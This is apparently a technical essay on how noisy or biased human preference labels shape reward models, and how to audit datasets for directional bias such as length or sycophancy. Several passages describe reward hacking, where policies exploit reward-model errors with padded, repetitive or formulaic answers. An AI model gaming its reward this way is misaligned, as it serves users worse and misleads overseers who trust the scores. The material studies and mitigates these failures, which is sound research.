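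Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, examined how the resulting errors vary from one reward model to another. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset and trained smaller reward models on each version.

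The experiment reversed 25% of labels to match how often people disagree, but two annotators who each err independently on only about 15% of pairs will disagree on about 25%. The experiment therefore represents one of the noisier human datasets rather than a typical one. A further test reversed 35% of labels, which corresponds to only 54.5% agreement between annotators.

Coste and colleagues saw overoptimization even with some reward models trained on the original labels, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also found it without label noise in the earlier experiment that this work extends. But with best-of-N sampling, Coste and colleagues found the effect hard to see until they added noise, even when choosing from up to 12,500 responses. Overoptimized policies tended to write long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one named the right airport and then repeatedly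 said that it was a major hub.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the data. The five models disagreed much more when the labels were noisy. Best-of-N sampling on their average score still led to overoptimization, because a single model that greatly overrates a response can pull up the average. When the researchers used the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models, they saw no overoptimization. Using several reward models improved final quality by about 30% without noise and by up to 75% with it.

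Taking the lowest score works only if at least one of the five reward models doesn't overrate the response. Its success suggests that many of the exploitable errors came from how each model happened to fit the labels and were not shared by all five. Under reinforcement learning, the method also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

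### What a reward model learns from swapped labels

With a much larger dataset, the effects of noise were milder. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used all 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them. The data already contained errors. Its agreement rate is about 63%, so if those errors were all random and independent, roughly a quarter of the labels could have been wrong before any swaps. Swapping a random 30% would then leave about 40% wrong.

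| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy on unswapped labels | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 (0.39 by rank) |

Accuracy barely changed at low swap rates, but with 10% of labels swapped, the reward model reversed the original model's ranking on 11% of test pairs. Most of these reversals cancelled out in the accuracy score because many of them corrected the original model's mistakes. Two models trained on the same labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps may not have caused all 11%.

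Scores also followed length more closely as the swaps increased. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the first figure is an ordinary correlation and the second is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses by score and by length. The ordinary correlation rises to 0.29 at 30% swaps and then drops, because at 50% the scores bunch closely together.

Random swaps weaken any preference for length in the labels by the same proportion as every other preference. The preference for length may survive better because it is easy to learn, while finer judgments need more data. At a 50% swap rate, this explanation no longer works, because any preference left in the labels is due to chance. The reward model must have either learned a chance pattern in the labels or already tended to score longer text higher before training on them.

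Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment with HelpSteer2 is another sign that random labels do not produce a neutral reward model. The model they trained entirely on random grades was close to chance overall, but it was right on 67% of RewardBench's reasoning questions and 44% of its hard chat questions. A model whose scores favoured no feature would get about 50% on each, so this model's scores followed some pattern that a policy could learn.

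Wu also tested using such scores to select responses. For each of 200 prompts, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then measured their quality with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. When that same model was used for selection, its score for the chosen responses rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels increased, and it was effectively zero at 50%, where the labels carry no information about preference. Even then, the reward model's own scores for the responses it selected rose steadily, as they did for every other reward model.

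By this standard, selection with the worst reward model brought no benefit but did no harm. Confident wrong predictions didn't become more common, so the reward models' predictions became less confident rather than reversing the annotators' preferences. But the standard came from the same human labels, and its scores already rose with length, so it could not have detected a loss of quality that those labels reward. Wu also didn't train a policy, which could search much further than 64 responses.

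Swaps on close pairs did the most damage. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two responses had the most similar scores nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. For the smaller of Wu's two reward models, swaps on close pairs reversed 40% of the rankings on test pairs, compared with 23% for swaps on clear pairs.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, in which errors fell mostly on close pairs and did little harm. But their simulated annotators still chose the better response in those pairs slightly more often than the worse one. Wu reversed every close pair in the affected 30%, as if annotators had got them all wrong. People who can't tell two responses apart would get about half of them right. Wu's result therefore applies more to consistent errors on close pairs than to guessing.

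### When annotators miss some errors and not others

Annotators can also be more likely to make mistakes about some responses than about others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* calls this instance-dependent noise and shows that ordinary training mainly fits the wrong labels where the probability of error is high, even if most labels in the dataset are right.

Suppose a polished answer contains a factual error and a plainer answer is correct. Annotators notice the error 20% of the time, and when they do, they always choose the correct answer. When they miss it, they choose the polished answer 70% of the time. The polished answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of comparisons, which gives it an advantage of 0.24 points under the Bradley-Terry formula.

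No annotator here prefers false answers, and whether each one notices the error depends on chance. Two annotators agree on only 51% of these pairs, about as often as two coin flips would match. Adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate. A majority of three picks the wrong answer 59% of the time, and a majority of a very large number picks it almost every time.

The wrong answer wins most comparisons only if annotators usually miss the error and, when they miss it, tend to favor the wrong answer. Their oversights then become a directional bias, because something other than quality, such as polish, decides their choice. If annotators who missed the error chose at random, the wrong answer would win only 40% of comparisons. The correct answer would also win most comparisons if annotators noticed the error more than 29% of the time.

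It is hard to say how common this is. The same paper used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. The flagged share ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%, and was 39% in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Such tools look for labels that contradict a model's predictions, so they can flag labels that reflect a legitimate minority taste and miss errors the model has learned to predict. Still, the wide range makes it doubtful that one error rate applies to all preference data.

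### Why more labels remove one kind of error and not the other

The errors a reward model learns from chance patterns in the labels shrink as the dataset grows, and they differ from one dataset to the next. In the example with 1,000 irrelevant features, a second dataset of the same size would again contain about 25 lucky features, but probably no more than one or two would be the same as before. A real 55% preference for flattery would appear in both datasets, and more data from the same annotators would not remove it.

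Experiments support the claim about size. Coste and colleagues kept the noise at 25% and trained on more data, and the resulting responses improved. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on how far optimization can improve quality, in a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a bell curve:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by about 2.3, which in best-of-N sampling means choosing from about ten times as many responses. Noisy labels don't change the limit, but they reduce how much of the improvement the proof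 can guarantee.

Reward models trained on the same labels can share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models built on separately pretrained language models, which differ more than models that share their pretraining. Policies still found many exploits that every reward model in a group rewarded. Agreement among reward models therefore doesn't prove that annotators had a directional bias. The models may have learned the same chance pattern from the same labels, or may generalise badly in the same way. Training them on separate sets of labels would rule out a shared chance pattern, but not directional bias or shared poor generalisation.

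Recent systems still have the problem. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model against reward models for counselling and for fiction. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

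They then added about 15,000 comparisons, aimed at the exploits they had found, to the counselling reward model's original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), but the policy exploited it too, mostly in new ways. One would expect this if a reward model has many accidental errors. But the policy would probably have switched to new exploits even if annotators' biases had caused all the exploits, because the added data targeted the old ones. Nobody has shown whether people prefer counsellors who begin with "Okay".

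Random label noise can leave a reward model with accidental errors, and optimizing a policy hard enough will exploit them. The risk is greatest when the labels are few and very noisy and the policy is loosely constrained. Random disagreement doesn't favour any feature in advance, so a low agreement rate gives no reason to expect a policy to become longer-winded or more flattering. An agreement rate near 60% is therefore a reason to collect more labels or to optimize less. Neither step would correct a directional bias, such as annotators choosing a polished, false answer over a plain, correct one 56% of the time.

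## How to look for directional bias in a preference dataset

An agreement rate cannot show directional bias, so researchers have to compare annotators' choices with some standard of quality and check whether the errors correlate with a feature such as length. The labels provide only part of the information needed for this, and the rest has to come from outside the dataset.

### Adding annotators to each pair

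Having several people vote on the same pair reduces random errors but not shared ones. When Stiennon and colleagues took a vote of three annotators, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if all errors were independent. The 78% is calculated from the annotators' 72% agreement with each other, which corresponds to an error rate e of about 16.8% under the same assumption.

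A majority of three is wrong when at least two of its members are, which happens on 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7.5%, of pairs. A researcher who also errs on 16.8% of pairs agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 ≈ 0.78.

Most of the errors therefore behaved as if they were independent. A vote would not have corrected them if they had been guesses on hard pairs. Stiennon and colleagues gave no margin of error for the 77%, so the one-point shortfall means little.

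A bias that annotators and researchers share would not affect this result. If only annotators had the bias, the two groups should agree with each other less than the members of each group agree among themselves. Suppose annotators all made the same mistake on 10% of pairs and researchers never did. If annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers with each other 73%, the two groups would agree on about 65% of pairs. The measured rates were between 72% and 77%, so annotators are unlikely to share an error that large unless the researchers made it too. A shared error on 5% of pairs is harder to rule out, because it would give about 69% agreement between the groups.

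### Patterns in the disagreements

Reidsma and Carletta, whose simulation compared random errors with overuse of one label, also proposed a check for real data. It uses only the items on which two annotators disagree and tests whether one annotator's label helps predict the other's. One label shouldn't help predict the other if the disagreements follow no pattern. In their example, one annotator often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both kinds correctly, so the same combination of labels keeps recurring.

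This check has to change for preference labels because annotators who disagree about two responses have always made opposite choices. One label can therefore always be predicted from the other, whatever caused the disagreement. Researchers can instead record which annotator chose the longer response in each disagreement. If Ana and Ben disagree on 100 pairs for reasons unrelated to length, Ana will usually have chosen the longer response in 40 to 60 of them. If she chose it in 80, she and Ben have different preferences about length.

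Counting who picked the longer response when Ana and Ben disagree does not reveal a preference for length that they share. If each picks the longer response on a random 84% of pairs, each is equally likely to have picked it when they disagree, so the count is still about 50–50. Reidsma and Carletta also warn that finding no pattern does not rule one out, for instance when too few items have two labels.

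*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), a paper on training with biased labels, proves that no analysis of votes alone can avoid this problem. The proof uses a Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator adds a personal bonus to responses with some feature. The votes determine how the bonuses differ between annotators, but not their average. Suppose Ana chooses the longer of two otherwise similar answers 73% of the time and Ben chooses it 50% of the time. Two explanations fit these votes equally well: length is worth nothing and Ana overvalues it by one point, or length is worth one point and Ben undervalues it by one point.

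The differences are easy to recover. In a simulation with 60 annotators, the estimated bonuses for two features correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the missing average from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased.

### Relabelling a sample and counting errors by direction

Suppose experts relabel 500 pairs and find that annotators were wrong on 100. The table shows four ways those errors could fall.

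| Dataset | Pairs where the longer answer is better | Errors favouring longer | Errors favouring shorter | Error rate where shorter is better | Error rate where longer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 50 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 250 | 80 | 20 | 32% | 8% |
| C | 400 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| D | 400 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 12.5% |

Annotators are right on 80% of pairs in both A and B. If their errors are independent apart from any length bias, the agreement rates are close, at 68% and 71%. But longer answers win 50% of comparisons in A and 62% in B. The average log-odds in favour of the longer answer, which predict the reward gap, are 0 in A and 0.84 in B, assuming that the error rate is the same for all pairs where the longer answer is better, and likewise for all pairs where it is worse. If errors were equally likely to favour the longer or the shorter answer, 100 errors would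 rarely split more unevenly than 60–40, so an 80–20 split is strong evidence of bias.

Error counts alone can mislead when one kind of answer is usually better. In C, the errors split 80–20 against longer answers, but the error rates are equal because annotators had more chances to make that mistake. In D, the errors split evenly, but annotators are four times as likely to err when the shorter answer is better. Researchers should compare the error rates in the last two columns, and repeat the count for features other than length and for each type of prompt.

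Detecting a small bias requires a large sample. It takes about 400 errors to distinguish a 55–45 split in their direction from an even one, and finding that many means relabelling about 2,000 pairs if a fifth of the labels are wrong.

An expert's random mistakes need not hide a directional bias. If the expert in B also erred at random on 10% of pairs, the annotators would appear to make 95 errors in favour of longer answers and 35 in favour of shorter ones, which is still a difference of 60. But an expert who shared the annotators' preference for length would hide the bias.

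Researchers depend less on experts when they use pairs in which the correct choice is already known. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one to three wrong numbers, names or dates in one of two long answers. Three annotators picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average, excluding ties. If researchers choose at random which answer gets the errors, the longer answer will be the more accurate one in about half of the pairs, and they can count the wrong choices as in the table.

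Known differences in quality are harder to create when quality involves more than facts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons. The lawyers favoured the answer intended to be better only 66.9% of the time, but their pooled choices put the three levels close to the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, so individual errors mostly cancelled out. However, the better answers may also have been longer or more polished, and lawyers judging by those features would then have produced the same order.

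Researchers can also relabel the pairs they most suspect. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training label affects a reward model, and uses those estimates to find labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data that may be biased. New annotators then judged 100 of the pairs suspected of length bias without seeing the original labels. The response the original annotators chose often contained false information, while the rejected one was relatively accurate. Relabeling suspected pairs can show that such labels exist, but measuring how common they are requires a random sample.

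Expert checking becomes expensive when preferences are nearly even, because careful annotators also often disagree with the expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that a company that can afford that much checking could have experts label the data instead, and would still need a way to assess the experts.

### Editing one feature at a time

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Relabelling does not show which feature caused an annotator's error, but comparing answers edited to vary one feature can. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, keeps the side effects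 of rewriting from being mistaken for effects of the feature.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. If the two versions in a pair are equally good, unbiased annotators should choose each about half the time. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

The same researchers counted features in 2,500 ordinary training comparisons. When only one response contained jargon, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time. That lead could come from the jargon itself or from expertise that tends to accompany it. Edited pairs can show which.

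It is difficult to make the two versions equal in quality, though, because padding makes an answer worse for most readers. Unbiased annotators would therefore choose the padded version less than half the time, and a result of 50% could be a sign of bias. A hundred pairs also give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a 55% preference. The result applies only to the people who judged the edited pairs. To test an existing workforce, developers would have to mix such pairs into its ordinary work, with the usual instructions and time limits.

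### Predicting labels from features

Edited pairs cover only the features someone thought to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues look for features automatically in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). They convert the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers keep only descriptions that match new examples. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

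Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The first steps use no labels, so developers can run them before paying annotators. If the responses in every pair are the same in some feature, the labels cannot show whether annotators are biased toward or against it.

If the dataset records which annotator gave each label, the regression can also separate shared preferences from individual ones. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

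In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) start from a fixed list of traits. A language model marks which response in each pair shows each trait more, and the researchers compare those marks with people's choices. For each trait, they multiply kappa by the share of pairs in which both the model and the person picked a response. With chance agreement set at 50%, the result equals the share of all pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the one with less.

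In MultiPref, that difference for wordier responses was 30 to 32 percentage points among experts and 37 among other annotators. If experts are the better judges of quality, the other annotators' extra 5 to 7 points are probably bias. The 30 or so points that both groups share could come from bias or from wordier answers being better, and the votes don't show which.

The main weakness of these methods is that they find only correlations. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their representation of meaning probably does not capture correctness. Their method would therefore be poor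 at finding a preference for persuasive falsehoods.

Testing features separately can miss the effects of combinations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analyzed Anthropic's data and found that length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each had weak effects, but that interactions between them influenced what models learned.

Changing the suspected labels and retraining a model gives stronger evidence of bias. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to Chatbot Arena often chose unsafe answers over refusals. When they reversed the 1,000 labels that most clearly showed this preference and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear change in its other abilities.

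### Changes in annotators over time

An annotator's standards can shift during a project, and a dataset with timestamps may show when. Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often annotators favoured one source would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

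Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for stress that looks for more specific patterns. Annotators' choices might drift during a work session or after a run of distressing prompts, and many annotators might change at once after a change in working conditions. Researchers can estimate exposure to distressing prompts from the share of sensitive prompts in a person's recent work, and session length from timestamps. They then have to control for prompt topic, the model that wrote the responses, and changes in instructions. If no drift remains, the stress hypothesis is weaker, though annotators who are equally stressed throughout a project would show no drift either.

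Shared working conditions also make every margin of error in these tests too narrow. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators who give one label each and work in groups of 200. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

The audit has no results yet. The planned pilot would examine three versions of one open model, using 200 prompts, and measure things like how early a reply validates the user's feelings. It could show whether the measurements work, but not whether annotators' stress caused any patterns it finds.

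Asking people to label the same items again is simpler. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 annotators relabelled deliberately contentious items from four language tasks after two weeks. They matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7%. The researchers hoped that combining the two rates would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones, but their experiment did not confirm this. Repeat labels measure how much a person varies, but they can't reveal a stable bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

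### Watching which features grow during training

Training a policy gives the most direct evidence of what it can exploit. Ferrara and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train two models on MultiPref, where annotators favoured much longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting roughly 73% of the time each.

| Model | Average length in tokens, before and after | Answers with Markdown, before and after |
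|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 289, 385 | 58.3%, 61.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 310, 378 | 56.0%, 56.7% |

The trained models' answers clearly got longer, but the changes in their formatting were within the margin of error. So the size of a bias in the labels does not by itself show how far a policy will follow it. Both trained models were still better at predicting annotators' choices when only one response had Markdown, which suggests they had learned the preference even though the formatting of their own answers barely changed.

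Developers need to watch many features at once, because correcting for one can change others. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an existing length correction at its published strength, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%.

A feature can become more common during training because it makes answers better, so its growth does not prove bias. The summaries in the Reddit project also became longer during training. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the rate at which people preferred them to human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points. The largest model's summaries still won about 65% of comparisons, so length explained only part of their success.

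A feature can also grow because of a chance pattern in the labels. Developers could check for this by training again on labels for new pairs.

### What a dataset paper would have to report

Shen and colleagues proposed comparing preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content. Those measures help a developer decide how much data to collect, but not which way the errors point. For a reader to judge whether a policy could exploit the labels, a paper would also have to report:

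- every label before filtering, with a code for the annotator, the time and the order in which the responses appeared;
- how researchers produced the responses, and how often the two in a pair differ in length, formatting, agreement with the user and other likely features;
- the results of blind relabelling on a random sample, with separate error rates for pairs where the response with each feature is better and where it is worse;
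- annotators' choices on edited pairs, with margins of error and a separate check that the two versions are equally good;
- how often a starting policy produces each feature, and how that frequency and independently measured quality change as training continues.

The relabelled sample and the edited pairs would show how large a reward advantage to expect for each feature. The feature's starting frequency would show whether a policy could find that advantage, and the quality measurements would show whether pursuing it does harm.

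Few public datasets identify who gave each label, so Ferrara and colleagues had to rely on MultiPref, one of the exceptions. They recommend treating annotators' codes and estimates of each annotator's bias as personal data. A publisher that cannot release individual labels could still report the error rates by direction, which can be calculated without knowing who made each error.
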